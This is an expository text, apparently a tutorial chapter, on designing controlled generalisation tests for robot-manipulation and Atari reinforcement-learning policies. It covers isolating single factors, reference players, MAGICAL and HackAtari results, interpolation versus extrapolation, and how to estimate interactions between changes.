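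When a factor is relevant to the task, a high score after changing it can be a sign of failure. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) separates plausible changes, such as a paraphrased instruction, under which performance should hold up, from unrealistic ones, under which it should drop. The policies had learned by imitation, and the test instructions mixed words with pictures of objects. On the easiest of four levels, one model succeeded in 82.7% of cases with normal instructions and in 56.7%, still well above chance, when random words replaced the real ones. Some of that success is legitimate, because the pictures remained and a person shown a block and a bowl might guess what to do. But testing only paraphrases would have suggested that the model understood its instructions, when it may have made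 only limited use of them. It is therefore worth adding a condition that removes or scrambles any factor that should matter.

### One policy must be able to pass every test

Some changes make a test unfair however good the policy is. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should admit one policy that is optimal in all its training and test tasks. For a set of contexts, this means that some policy π* satisfies

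$$R(\pi^*, c) = \max_{\pi} R(\pi, c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C_{train} \cup C_{test}$$

Suppose a workspace has a red region and a blue region. In training, the red one always earns the reward. In testing, the context picks red or blue with equal probability, and nothing in the image shows which. A policy that goes to red with probability *q* succeeds with probability *q* when red pays and 1 − *q* when blue pays. Its expected test score is

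$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *q* is. A policy that was perfect in training will show a gap of 50 percentage points, and no amount of better learning could reduce it. The remedy is to show the goal, for example with a coloured light or an instruction. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about changes in reward, and observe that one environment in their survey, MDP Playground, has no way of describing the changed reward to the agent.

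Irpan (2019), in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, says that a change in dynamics must be observable to the policy, or the problem isn't well-founded. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out much current testing. For example, MAGICAL's friction does not appear in any single image, and Gao and colleagues give two of their 22 axes to purely behavioural factors, which they note are by definition invisible at the start.

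The requirement is easier to meet than it looks, for two reasons. First, a policy that remembers earlier steps can work out the friction from how far a block slides. MAGICAL's policies receive the last four frames, about half a second of movement, which may be enough for a rough estimate. Second, the principle requires an optimal policy, but many tests record only success. A robot that starts with a gentle push can finish the task on a slippery or a sticky surface, though it will take longer than one that knew the friction in advance. If the score is a success rate, the test is fair. If the score rewards speed, part of the gap comes from the time any policy needs to work out the friction, and the tester should compare the policy with the best one possible given the same observations.

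In imitation learning, the policy can learn the goal only from the demonstrations, so they must also make the right behaviour clear in every variant. This is why MoveToCorner has no Layout variant. Similarly, CountPlus in MatchRegions changes the number of blocks but not the number of goal regions, because the demonstrations don't show what to do with two regions.

### How finely to divide an axis

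Dividing an axis makes sense when its parts require different behaviour. In a task where the robot pushes every red block into a region, turning a green block yellow shouldn't change what the robot does, but turning it red gives the robot another block to deliver. The number of blocks can be divided similarly. An extra green block in a far corner changes only what the robot sees, one in the robot's path forces a detour, and an extra red block has to be delivered. ★-Gen separates the first two cases (as distractors and clutter) but has no category for the third.

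Coarse axes lose this kind of information. Gao and colleagues criticise earlier work on RT-2, a vision-language-action model, for grouping many visual and behavioural changes under "behavior generalization". Very fine axes apply only to some tasks. For example, Colosseum, another robot suite, has an axis for changes to the receiving object, such as the rack in "put wine in rack". That axis doesn't apply to tasks without a receiving object. ★-Gen's levels are a compromise, with categories that apply to every task and factors that may not.

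The number of trials a study can run also limits how finely it can divide the axes. In one of their two case studies, Gao and colleagues tested 55 changed conditions on a real robot, with five trials per condition for each model. That is 275 trials per model over 13 axes, or about 21 per axis. Splitting every axis in two would leave about ten trials for each half, too few to detect anything but very large effects.

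If policies that do well on one axis reliably do well on another, one test can cover both. Gao and colleagues checked this by correlating success across the models they tested. The average correlation between axes in the same category was 0.84 for visual changes, 0.87 for semantic + behavioural, 0.36 for visual + behavioural and −0.07 for semantic. Between axes in different categories it was 0.02. Merging the semantic axes would therefore be a mistake, and Gao and colleagues suggest these axes require different kinds of reasoning. The high correlations are less trustworthy because the main comparison had only three models, and the benchmark lists only two semantic + behavioural axes, so the 0.87 appears to come from a single pair.

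A single change to a task may alter several properties of the scene at once. Gao and colleagues restrict ★-Gen to "atomic" perturbations, which they loosely define as involving one change. Replacing a carrot with a zucchini counts as atomic, although the object's name, colour, shape and size all change. This is a sensible way to test whether a kitchen robot can handle new vegetables, but finding out why it failed requires changing those properties separately, as far as that is possible with real vegetables.

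The type of factor also determines whether a test can go beyond the training range. Kirk and colleagues distinguish factors whose values have an order, such as count or friction, from those that are a set of options, such as game modes. In MAGICAL, colour is a set of options (red, green, blue and yellow), so no colour lies beyond the training range. An experimenter who wants to test extrapolation in colour has to define it by a measurable quantity such as brightness.

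### Axes missing from the list

Gao and colleagues claim their seven categories are exhaustive for policies with these inputs and outputs, but don't claim this for the 22 axes, which they collected from the literature. That literature has gaps. Of 15 earlier works in their comparison, only two tested changes to hidden properties of objects, such as mass or friction. Several simulated suites had no semantic axes, and one suite of language tests had no purely visual ones.

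Environments tend to leave out the axes that are hard to build tests for. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the initial state and 29 the observation, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues explain that it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated scene than to write a physics engine with adjustable settings. These figures are from 2021, but the difference in effort remains. Policies could still fail on an axis that was left out because it was hard to build.

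The tasks behind a list of axes also limit what it covers. Neither ★-Gen nor F-ACIL has an axis for count, although CountPlus, which varies count together with other factors, was the hardest change in MAGICAL's pooled results. Most of the robot tasks behind these newer lists involve moving one object, so the number of targets rarely matters. Someone whose robot must clear a whole table would need to add count as an axis.

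A tester can look for missing axes by asking whether each factor of the environment could belong to each of the seven categories. This check revealed the colour change in MatchRegions above. It also helps to keep one mixed test, drawn from the conditions in which the policy will operate. If the policy does much worse on that test than its per-axis scores would suggest, an axis may be missing from the list, or several listed changes may be harder together than separately.

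### The objection that the choice is subjective

Two competent people can divide the same environment into different axes, and their per-axis profiles will then differ even if the policy and the trials are the same. Gao and colleagues raise and accept this objection. They say that categorising generalisation, including choosing the axes and factors, is inherently subjective and that other groupings are possible. Their stated aim is to give the discussion more structure, using concepts people can interpret, such as "task-relevant objects" and "verbs". They also say that whether all axes are equally important depends on the application.

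This is a reasonable defence of having a taxonomy, but on this view no particular list is the right one. The claim that the categories are exhaustive also leaves some room for judgement. A change is behavioural if it would make the expert act differently. An expert would grip a carrot very slightly differently if it were two millimetres thicker, so by the literal definition that is a behavioural change, though hardly anyone would count it as one. Gao and colleagues considered measuring how far a perturbation takes a task from its base version, but left this to future work because such distances are hard to define.

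Subjective grouping does less harm when the individual results are public. For their second case study, Gao and colleagues regrouped the test conditions from an earlier evaluation of Gemini Robotics, a Google DeepMind robot model, under ★-Gen's axes. Any reader can do the same if a paper describes each condition and gives its score. A designer can also fix the axes before seeing any results, which rules out choosing them to make a favoured policy look better. Neither measure helps with conditions that nobody tested, so a wrong grouping is much easier to fix than a missing condition.

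## Building tests that change one thing at a time

After listing the axes, the experimenter builds at least one test variant for each. Changing the chosen factor is usually easy. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else the same and then checking that it stayed the same.

### The procedure

Suppose the task is MAGICAL's MatchRegions, in which the robot collects the blocks that match the goal region's colour, and the axis is colour. The steps are:

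1. Fix the base condition. Save the full context of every base instance, down to the friction. If the policy trained on a range of contexts, draw a fixed sample from that range.
2. Copy each saved instance and change only the factor under test.
3. Keep the other factors, the random seeds, the horizon, the scoring rule and the rule for picking actions the same.
4. Check that a player can still complete the changed task, and that doing nothing doesn't complete it.
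5. Run at least one reference player, meaning a player whose ability is already known, on the base condition and on every variant.

Write $c_1, \dots, c_N$ for the base instances and $c_n^{(i)}$ for instance *n* with factor *i* changed. The estimated effect of factor *i* on policy π is then

$$\Delta_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[R(\pi, c_n) - R(\pi, c_n^{(i)})\bigr]$$

Each instance serves as its own comparison, so a scene that happens to be hard counts on both sides of the subtraction.

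Changing one factor can alter the rest of a scene even when the random seed stays the same. Suppose a generator first draws two random numbers per block to set the positions, then one per block to set the colours. With three blocks, the first six numbers set the positions and the next three set the colours. With a fourth block, the seventh and eighth numbers set its position, so every colour comes from a later number and the original blocks change colour. Giving each factor its own stream of random numbers prevents this, as does editing saved instances. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) presents Labyrinth, a maze environment that stores each maze in a short text file the experimenter can edit and reload.

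All variants of a MAGICAL task have the same horizon. In MatchRegions it is 120 steps, or 15 seconds at eight actions a second, and every episode runs to the end. Toyer and colleagues chose a fixed length because ending an episode early would reveal information about the goal.

The scoring rule has to mean the same thing in both conditions, which is harder than using the same code. The MatchRegions rule is

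$$S = \frac{\text{matching blocks in the region}}{\text{all matching blocks}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{other blocks in the region}}{\text{all blocks in the region}}\right)$$

Because the score uses fractions, a perfect episode gets 1 whether there are two matching blocks or five. MakeLine instead gives 1 if every block is in the line, 0.5 if one is out and 0 otherwise, so leaving out two blocks of eight scores 0, the same as leaving out two of four. Labyrinth adjusts for path length. It subtracts a small amount for each step and adds a bonus at the goal that grows with the length of the shortest route, so the shortest route scores a total of 1 in every maze.

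Toyer and colleagues left out variants that would make a task impossible or let a robot complete it by doing nothing. They also constrained the random choices so that MatchRegions always contains at least one matching block and FixColour exactly one mismatched block. In one Labyrinth setting, some tiles are covered with breakable ice, and stepping on one ends the episode. The generator accepts only mazes with at least two routes to the goal and puts ice only on tiles that belong to one of them, so a safe route remains.

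### When a variant changes more than its name

The most common fault in a factorised suite is a variant that changes several factors under the name of one. MAGICAL's CountPlus is a clear example, since it randomises positions, colours and shapes along with the count. The "Plus" hints at this and the paper states it openly, but a reader who sees only a column of scores will take it for a test of count. These are GAIL's scores on MatchRegions:

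| Variant | Positions | Colours | Shapes | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Same | Same | Same | Same | 0.94 |
| Shape | Same | Same | Changed | Same | 0.93 |
| Colour | Same | Changed | Same | Same | 0.31 |
| Layout | Changed | Same | Same | Same | 0.21 |
| CountPlus | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | 0.14 |
| Missing control | Changed | Changed | Changed | Same | Not measured |

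The score falls by 0.80 between the demonstration condition and CountPlus. That drop can't be attributed to count alone, because moving things around lowers the score by 0.73 on its own and recolouring lowers it by 0.63.

The effect of count can't be calculated from the other rows either. If each change leaves the same share of the score whatever else has changed, then Layout (22%), Colour (33%) and Shape (99%) would together reduce 0.94 to about 0.07. The actual CountPlus score is higher, so changing the count would appear to have helped. If a combined change is instead only as bad as its worst part, the expected score is 0.21, and changing the count would appear to have lowered the score by 0.07. The data give no reason to prefer either assumption.

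The missing control would randomise positions, colours and shapes in the same way but keep the original number of blocks. The difference between the score on this control and the CountPlus score would be the effect of count under those conditions.

Other MAGICAL results suggest that position accounts for much of what looks like an effect of count. On the six tasks with both a Layout and a CountPlus variant, behavioural cloning averages almost the same on each (0.085 and 0.083), while GAIL averages 0.14 on Layout and 0.09 on CountPlus. CountPlus is the hardest change in the pooled results, but for behavioural cloning most of the pooled gap between CountPlus and Layout comes from MoveToRegion, which raises the Layout average and has no CountPlus variant.

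That doesn't show that count is harmless. A policy that scores 0.085 can hardly score any lower, and the missing control could also score near zero. A better test of count would start from the demonstration condition, where GAIL scores 0.94, and remove one non-matching block. Adding a block would isolate count less well, because the new block needs a position, a colour and a shape. The experimenter can copy the colour and shape of an existing block and average over several positions, but a policy may still react to the new block's position as well as to the change in count.

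### Side effects of a single change

Even an experimenter who edits exactly one component of the context may change other things that affect the score.

| Factor changed | What else may change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Contrast with the floor, number of matching blocks | Match the brightness, fix the number of matches |
| Position | Distance to travel, what the camera shows at the start | Record both and compare similar instances |
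| Count | Blocks that hide or obstruct one another, number of deliveries | Add non-matching blocks away from the robot's path |
| Shape | Area of the block, how the gripper holds it | Use shapes of equal area |
| Friction | Time needed for each push | Compare with a player that knows the friction |

MAGICAL's single-factor variants have some of these side effects. MatchRegions guarantees at least one matching block but doesn't fix the number, so recolouring the blocks can change how many the robot has to collect. The Layout variant changes the size of the goal region as well as its position. The robot-centred camera often cuts off part of the workspace, so a moved region may also start out of sight.

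Extra workload is the side effect most easily mistaken for a failure to generalise. If a robot needs 5 seconds to deliver a block, it can deliver three in a 15-second episode. With four matching blocks, its best possible score is 0.75, even if it could handle the fourth block as well as the others. Keeping the horizon fixed, as the rule requires, therefore lowers the score for a reason unrelated to generalisation. One solution is to run the variant twice, once with the original horizon and once with a horizon that keeps the time per delivery the same, and publish both scores.

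Whether a side effect is a fault depends on the test's purpose, as with swapping a carrot for a zucchini. The extra work belongs in a test of how a robot will cope with a fuller table, but not in a test of why it fails.

### Changing factors in existing games

Many established games have no settings for any of this, so experimenters have had to add them, sometimes by rewriting the game. *Toybox* (Foley and colleagues, 2018) reimplements several Atari games so that an experimenter can read and set their internal state. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty and colleagues placed a trained agent in slightly altered states of the Atari game Amidar and found that it made poor decisions there.

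Tan and colleagues' C-Procgen did the same for the seed-based Procgen games, so an experimenter could hold the seed fixed and change one parameter. But if the generator makes its random choices in sequence, changing a parameter can also reshuffle the rest of the level, as in the example of the fourth block. Comparing some levels before and after the change can show whether this has happened.

The other way is to change the game's memory while it runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this because the source code of the original Atari games is not public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting all ten to zero turns every car black. The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games.

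A memory edit may not do what the experimenter intended. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one moves the paddle, but overwriting the other has no effect because the game restores its value at the next step. An experimenter who edited the wrong cell would unknowingly test the policy on the original game and conclude that it was perfectly robust to the change.

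### Reference players

If a policy's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, either the policy has failed to generalise or the variant is harder for everyone. A reference player helps to tell these apart, and different players reveal different faults:

| Reference player | What its score can show |
|---|---|
| Does nothing, or acts at random | Whether the variant gives points for no skill |
| Replays recorded actions | Whether the change calls for different behaviour at all |
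| Cannot perceive the changed factor | Whether anything else changed |
| A person or a planning program | Whether the task is still solvable |
| A policy trained on the variant | Whether the training method can learn the variant |

Gavenski and Rodrigues criticised common imitation learning benchmarks by testing agents that only copy recorded actions. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and each episode starts from a slightly different place. They recorded one episode with a return of −106.45 and repeated its actions in 100 new episodes, regardless of the car's state. The average return was −104.87, above the −110 that counts as solving the task. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, an agent that copied the expert's action from the most similar recorded state earned 3,530, against the expert's 3,536. A high score after such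 small changes in the starting state is therefore very weak evidence of generalisation.

Testing an agent that cannot perceive the changed factor helps detect side effects of the change. One HackAtari variant of Breakout edits the game's memory to turn the paddle and ball red. The score of a policy trained on the ordinary screen image fell from 391 to 4. A policy given only a mask of where the objects are, without their colours, scored 259 before the edit and 256 after, so the edit probably did not also change how the ball moves.

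Delfosse and colleagues used both people and policies trained on the variant. They trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 10 million frames on either the original game or the variant. The people practised only on the original.

| Variant | PPO trained on original: original | PPO trained on original: variant | PPO trained on variant: variant | People: original | People: variant |
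|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Pong, PPO can learn the variant as well as the original, and people score about the same on both, so the fall in score from 16.0 to −12.6 comes from the change and not from a harder game. The evidence from Boxing is mixed. People did worse with one arm, which suggests a harder game, but a policy trained with one arm still wins easily.

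The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to reach her joey and also earns points by punching monkeys. People did far better once the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, so the variant is solvable. But a policy trained on the variant from the start scored 0, as did the policy trained on the original game. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO never encountered a reward for reaching the end of the level. Removing the monkeys made the climb safer but also removed an easy source of points. The original policy's fall to 0 may mean that it had never learned to climb to the joey, rather than that the safer level disrupted its play.

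The human scores are weak evidence on their own, since they come from as few as three people per game and vary widely. For the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, the average is 6,149 with a standard deviation of 5,097.

### Making the variant easier

Earlier tests of Atari agents often used harder versions of the games, so greater difficulty could explain any drop in performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by expanding HackAtari mainly with simplifications, meaning changes that leave human scores the same or raise them. Difficulty cannot explain why a policy does worse on an easier game. The expanded suite has more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of the variations should be no harder than the original game.

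In the original Pong, the opponent moves up or down to follow the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the easier variant, a program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position. The opponent becomes no stronger, but a policy that used its paddle to locate the ball can no longer do so.

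Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of policy that learn from the screen image, all trained by reinforcement learning on 200 million frames of the original games. They compared scores across 17 games and 32 variants, with 30 episodes of each. The table shows three of the six policies, with the score on the original game first and on the variant second. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusual episodes.

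| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and static | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

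The two Breakout rows show why colour shouldn't be treated as a single factor. Changing the colour of the blocks had little effect on PPO, but it failed almost completely when the paddle and ball changed colour. Stopping the cars in Freeway isn't a single factor either. In one variant with stopped cars, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA scored 35. In another, listed as stopping them at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA scored 11. Where the cars stop evidently matters, so "stopped cars" doesn't fully describe either test.

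To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues compute a relative change,

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

where *M* is the policy's score and *R* is the score of a random player in the same version of the game. Measuring *R* in both versions matters when a variant hands out points more freely. If a policy goes from 30 to 20 while the random player goes from 0 to 20, the policy has lost its whole advantage, and the formula gives −100% instead of −33%.

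For the human comparison, the researchers recruited about 130 people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134) and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised on the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with their scores recorded, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants. By contrast, IMPALA, which coped best of the six overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

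The two exceptions were Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The Bank Heist variant changes both the danger and the scoring by adding police cars that constantly chase the player and raising the reward for robbing a bank. All five policies tested on it scored 0, and the variant is hard to call a simplification. On the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, people's scores fell noticeably, but they had risen in the smaller 2024 study. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been tired or have learned routes that suited only the first maze.

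The design inflates the large difference between people and policies in two ways. Every person played the variant last, so they had more practice by then and could keep learning during the test, while the policies stayed fixed. A second group playing the original twice would show how much of the improvement came from practice. The researchers also picked the 15 variants partly because most policies did badly on them, so the "10 of 15" figure doesn't describe variants in general. Across all 32 variants, the policies' scores still fell overall, although IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players.

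Making a game easier doesn't rule out every other explanation, as with Kangaroo. Seaquest, a submarine game, may have the same problem. Delfosse and colleagues say the original rewards players for shooting enemies but not for rescuing divers. The variant removes the enemies, and PPO and IMPALA scored 0 on it. People's scores went up, so there must be another way to earn points, but the policies may never have needed it. A simplification is easiest to interpret when it keeps the usual source of reward, as the Pong variant does.

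### Checking that the test really differs from training

A variant can also fail by changing too little, as the MountainCar replay showed. Gavenski and Rodrigues designed Labyrinth so that an experimenter can verify the difference between training and test. Each maze is a grid of tiles with walls between some of them, plus a start and a goal. The program computes a short code (a hash) from the arrangement of the walls and rejects any maze whose code has already appeared, so no arrangement can occur twice within or across the training, validation and test sets.

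The experimenter can change the walls and keep the start and goal, or keep the walls and move only the start. In the version with a locked door, the experimenter can move only the key. When the start is at the bottom left and the goal is at the top right, most correct moves are up or right whatever the walls look like. Moving both the start and goal also makes the four directions about equally common, so a policy that merely favours up and right loses its advantage.

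Mazes with different walls can still have the same solution. Gavenski and Rodrigues note that small mazes are more likely to share a route from start to goal, and a policy could solve a test maze that shares its route with a training maze by repeating the memorised path. Since Labyrinth can list every route through a maze, an experimenter can compare solutions as well as walls and exclude test mazes whose shortest route already appears in training.

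They tested six imitation methods on 5 × 5 mazes, with 100 mazes in each set and the start and goal always in the same corners. Success on the training mazes ranged from 4% to 75%, but no method exceeded 5% on the test mazes. These figures partly reflect weak training. When behavioural cloning trained for ten times as long, its test success rose from 2% to 34%, and with a larger image-processing network it reached 53%. Both versions solved every training maze.

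Labyrinth also provides an unusually exact reference player, because the program can compute the best action from any tile. The experimenter can put a policy on each tile in turn and compare its choice with the best one. This can reveal differences between policies that both fail to reach the goal. For example, one may take a single wrong turn at a junction, while the other walks into walls all over the maze.

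## Setting the range and the combinations of changes

A variant that changes only the background can use plain wood or a dense pattern, and the choice affects the score. In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms by imitation and tested one on putting corn into a pot. Their policy succeeded in 90% of attempts across 10 unfamiliar backgrounds, but in only 54% across another set of 170, which ranged from simple to intricate patterns. Either figure could appear in a table as the policy's background score. The 36-point difference is about twice the policy's 17-point lead over the best competing method on the larger set.

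A tester therefore has to decide how far to change each factor, and then which factors to change together.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and unseen combinations

Kirk and colleagues explain the options with an environment that has two adjustable settings, friction and gravity. In some training episodes friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph, these contexts form two sides of a square that meet at the corner (1, 1). Test contexts then fall into these groups:

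| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Unseen combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Unseen combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

The two unseen combinations in the table fit a loose definition of the term, in which each value lies within its own training range but the two never occurred together. The survey's formal definition is stricter and requires the test context to lie inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), where friction and gravity always add up to at least 1.5. The two unseen combinations add up to 1.4 and 1.0, so both lie outside it.

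The looser definition covers tests of very different difficulty. At (0.9, 0.9), both settings are close to values used in training, whereas (0.5, 0.5) is the point in the square farthest from any training context. Pooling results from the two points hides this difference, so it is better to publish the values along with the label.

If a factor's values have an order, the tester can also leave a gap in the training range, for example by training with two, three, five or six blocks and testing with four. In a seed-based environment such as Procgen, it is hard to verify that a combination never appeared in training.

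### Which kinds of test are harder

Kirk and colleagues rank the kinds of test by expected difficulty, following earlier work by Ke and colleagues. From easiest to hardest:

1. Interpolation on an ordered factor, such as count, size or friction.
2. Familiar options of an unordered factor, such as colour or shape, in new combinations. An example is a red star, after training with red squares and blue stars.
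3. Extrapolation on an ordered factor.
4. An option of an unordered factor that never appeared in training, such as a purple block. Kirk and colleagues class this as extrapolation too.

Kirk and colleagues expect this ranking but did not measure it. They also expect a test to get harder as more factors take unfamiliar values, and easier as the training contexts become more numerous or more spread out. They see no reason for a policy trained by standard reinforcement learning to behave correctly at entirely unseen values. They think that requires something extra, such as knowledge from related environments, built-in assumptions about the variation, or the ability to adapt during the episode.

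The last item on the list is hard to apply to pretrained models. If a policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model, the pretraining images probably included purple objects even if no robot demonstration did, so "unseen" can only safely mean "absent from the robot data".

### What a count test measures

The same test can measure different things, depending on what the policy trained on. The table shows this for two tests of the block-pushing scene:

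| Number of blocks in training | Test with 4 blocks | Test with 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | Extrapolation from a single value | Extrapolation from a single value, much further |
| 2, 3, 5 or 6 | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| 2 to 10 | Familiar value | Familiar value |

A policy trained only with three blocks gets no training signal that the number can vary. Kirk and colleagues use this case to argue that a wider training range should help even when the test values lie outside it. Reporting that a policy copes with eight blocks is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows the range of block counts used in training.

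In MAGICAL, all demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement, so no factor varies during training. Toyer and colleagues note that the learner must therefore generalise from a single sample of the task's possible variants. The near-zero CountPlus scores are thus no evidence that behavioural cloning or GAIL would fail after training with varied numbers of blocks. According to Kirk and colleagues, training in a single context is so demanding that the benchmarks built on it have concentrated on visual changes. MAGICAL is unusual in also testing changes in layout and count after such training.

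### How far to push a factor

Three older suites show the range of approaches. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied continuous physical quantities, such as the agent's mass, in simple control tasks. *CausalWorld* (2020) offered both continuous settings and sets of options. It was the only one of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey that made it easy to test changes to the initial state, physics, observations and reward alike. The Distracting Control Suite (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) let users adjust visual distractions, such as object colours and camera angle.

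Kirk and colleagues judged the hardest combinations in the Distracting Control Suite unsolvable for the methods of the time. Such settings give later methods a target, but a setting cannot distinguish between policies if they all score zero or all pass. Testing at several levels of severity makes it more likely that at least one will reveal differences between the policies.

MAGICAL varies position at two levels, Jitter (a 5% shift) and Layout (a complete rearrangement). On MatchRegions, GAIL scores 0.92 on Jitter but only 0.21 on Layout, and the results don't show where between the two it starts to fail. If it works for shifts of up to 40%, it may be good enough for a workbench where people occasionally knock things, but not if it fails at 6%. Extra variants at 10%, 20% and 40% would show roughly where it fails.

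Wang and colleagues vary clutter more finely, from 0 to 10 irrelevant objects on the table. In a bowl-stacking task, the success rate of GenAug, an older method for generating extra training images, fell from 80% to 55% over that range. Their own policy still succeeded in 90% of attempts with 10 objects.

Changes along different axes have no common scale of severity, so there is no way to say whether moving a cup by 5 centimetres is a larger change than repainting it. A claim that a policy is weaker on position than on colour therefore holds only for the ranges tested. One way to make the axes more comparable is to base each range on the variation found where the policy will be used. For example, testers could measure how far cups move there in a week and test up to the distance that covers 95% of cases.

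### How many combinations to test

Suppose a suite has five factors with four levels each, one of them the base level. A full factorial design tests every combination, which takes 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, or 102,400 episodes at 100 per cell. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 cells, one for the base condition and three for each factor, but it cannot detect interactions because no cell changes more than one factor.

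An orthogonal array also needs 16 cells for this problem, arranged so that, for any two factors, every pair of levels occurs exactly once. Each level then appears in four cells, so a comparison between two levels of a factor uses 400 episodes per level instead of 100. This roughly halves the standard error.

The price of this precision is that main effects get mixed up with interactions. (The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factors.) A smaller array, with three factors at two levels each, shows how this happens. It uses four of the eight possible cells, and the scores are invented:

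| Position | Colour | Friction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | 0.9 |
| Base | Changed | Changed | 0.7 |
| Changed | Base | Changed | 0.7 |
| Changed | Changed | Base | 0.3 |

In this example, friction has no effect. Changing position or colour alone lowers the score by 0.2, and changing both lowers it by 0.6. The two cells with changed friction average 0.7, while the two with normal friction average 0.6, so changing the friction appears to raise the score by 0.1. This increase comes entirely from the interaction between position and colour, but a reader cannot tell that from the four scores alone.

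The 16-cell array has the same defect. Estimating the overall average and three effects for each of five factors uses all 16 results, leaving none for checking whether factors interact. The array also has no mild cells, because any two cells have exactly one level in common. If one cell is the base condition, every other cell changes four of the five factors at once. GAIL scores 0.14 on MatchRegions when everything changes, so a policy like that would probably score near the minimum in most cells. An orthogonal array suits policies that can cope with several changes and factors that barely interact, but a tester often doesn't know in advance whether either condition holds.

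Using fewer levels is often a better way to save episodes. With one changed level per factor, the base condition, five single changes and ten pairs take 16 cells. With three changed levels per factor, the base condition, single changes and pairs take 106 cells, about a tenth of the full design. Adding one cell in which all five factors change takes few extra episodes and can reveal some interactions among three or more factors.

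### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is a departure from what the single changes predict, so the tester needs a rule for making the prediction. Suppose a policy completes all 100 saved scenes in the base condition, fails in 30 of them after change A and in 40 after change B. If the combination spoils exactly those scenes that one of the changes spoils on its own, the result depends on how far the two groups of failures overlap:

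| Overlap between the failures | Scenes completed with both changes | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 60 | Lowest single score |
| What chance would produce | 42 | Product of the shares that survive |
| None | 30 | Sum of the losses |

A result below 30 would mean that the agent fails under the combination in some scenes where it succeeds under each change separately. A result above 60 would mean that one change prevents some of the failures that the other causes on its own.

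The product rule is a reasonable default because it assumes that the two changes cause failures independently. Write $s_0$ for the score in the base condition, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores after the single changes, and $s_{AB}$ for the score after both. The prediction and the interaction are then

$$\hat{s}_{AB} = s_0 \cdot \frac{s_A}{s_0} \cdot \frac{s_B}{s_0} = \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}, \qquad I_{AB} = s_{AB} - \hat{s}_{AB}$$

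A tester who runs every variant on the same saved scenes doesn't need to assume that the two changes cause failures independently. The tester can count the scenes in which the policy succeeded under both changes when each was applied alone, then compare that count with the number in which it succeeded when they were applied together. If the policy or the environment behaves randomly, each scene needs several runs.

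### Testing the product rule on MAGICAL

MAGICAL's All variant, which applies all the changes together, allows a rough check of how the scores for separate changes combine, although the published scores are averages over scenes. The MoveToRegion task is the clearest case because each episode counts as a success or a failure. For GAIL with the robot-centred view, multiplying the scores on Layout (0.71), Colour (0.40) and Dynamics (1.00) gives 0.28, and the measured score on All is 0.29. Taking the lowest single score would give 0.40, and subtracting the summed losses from 1 would give 0.11.

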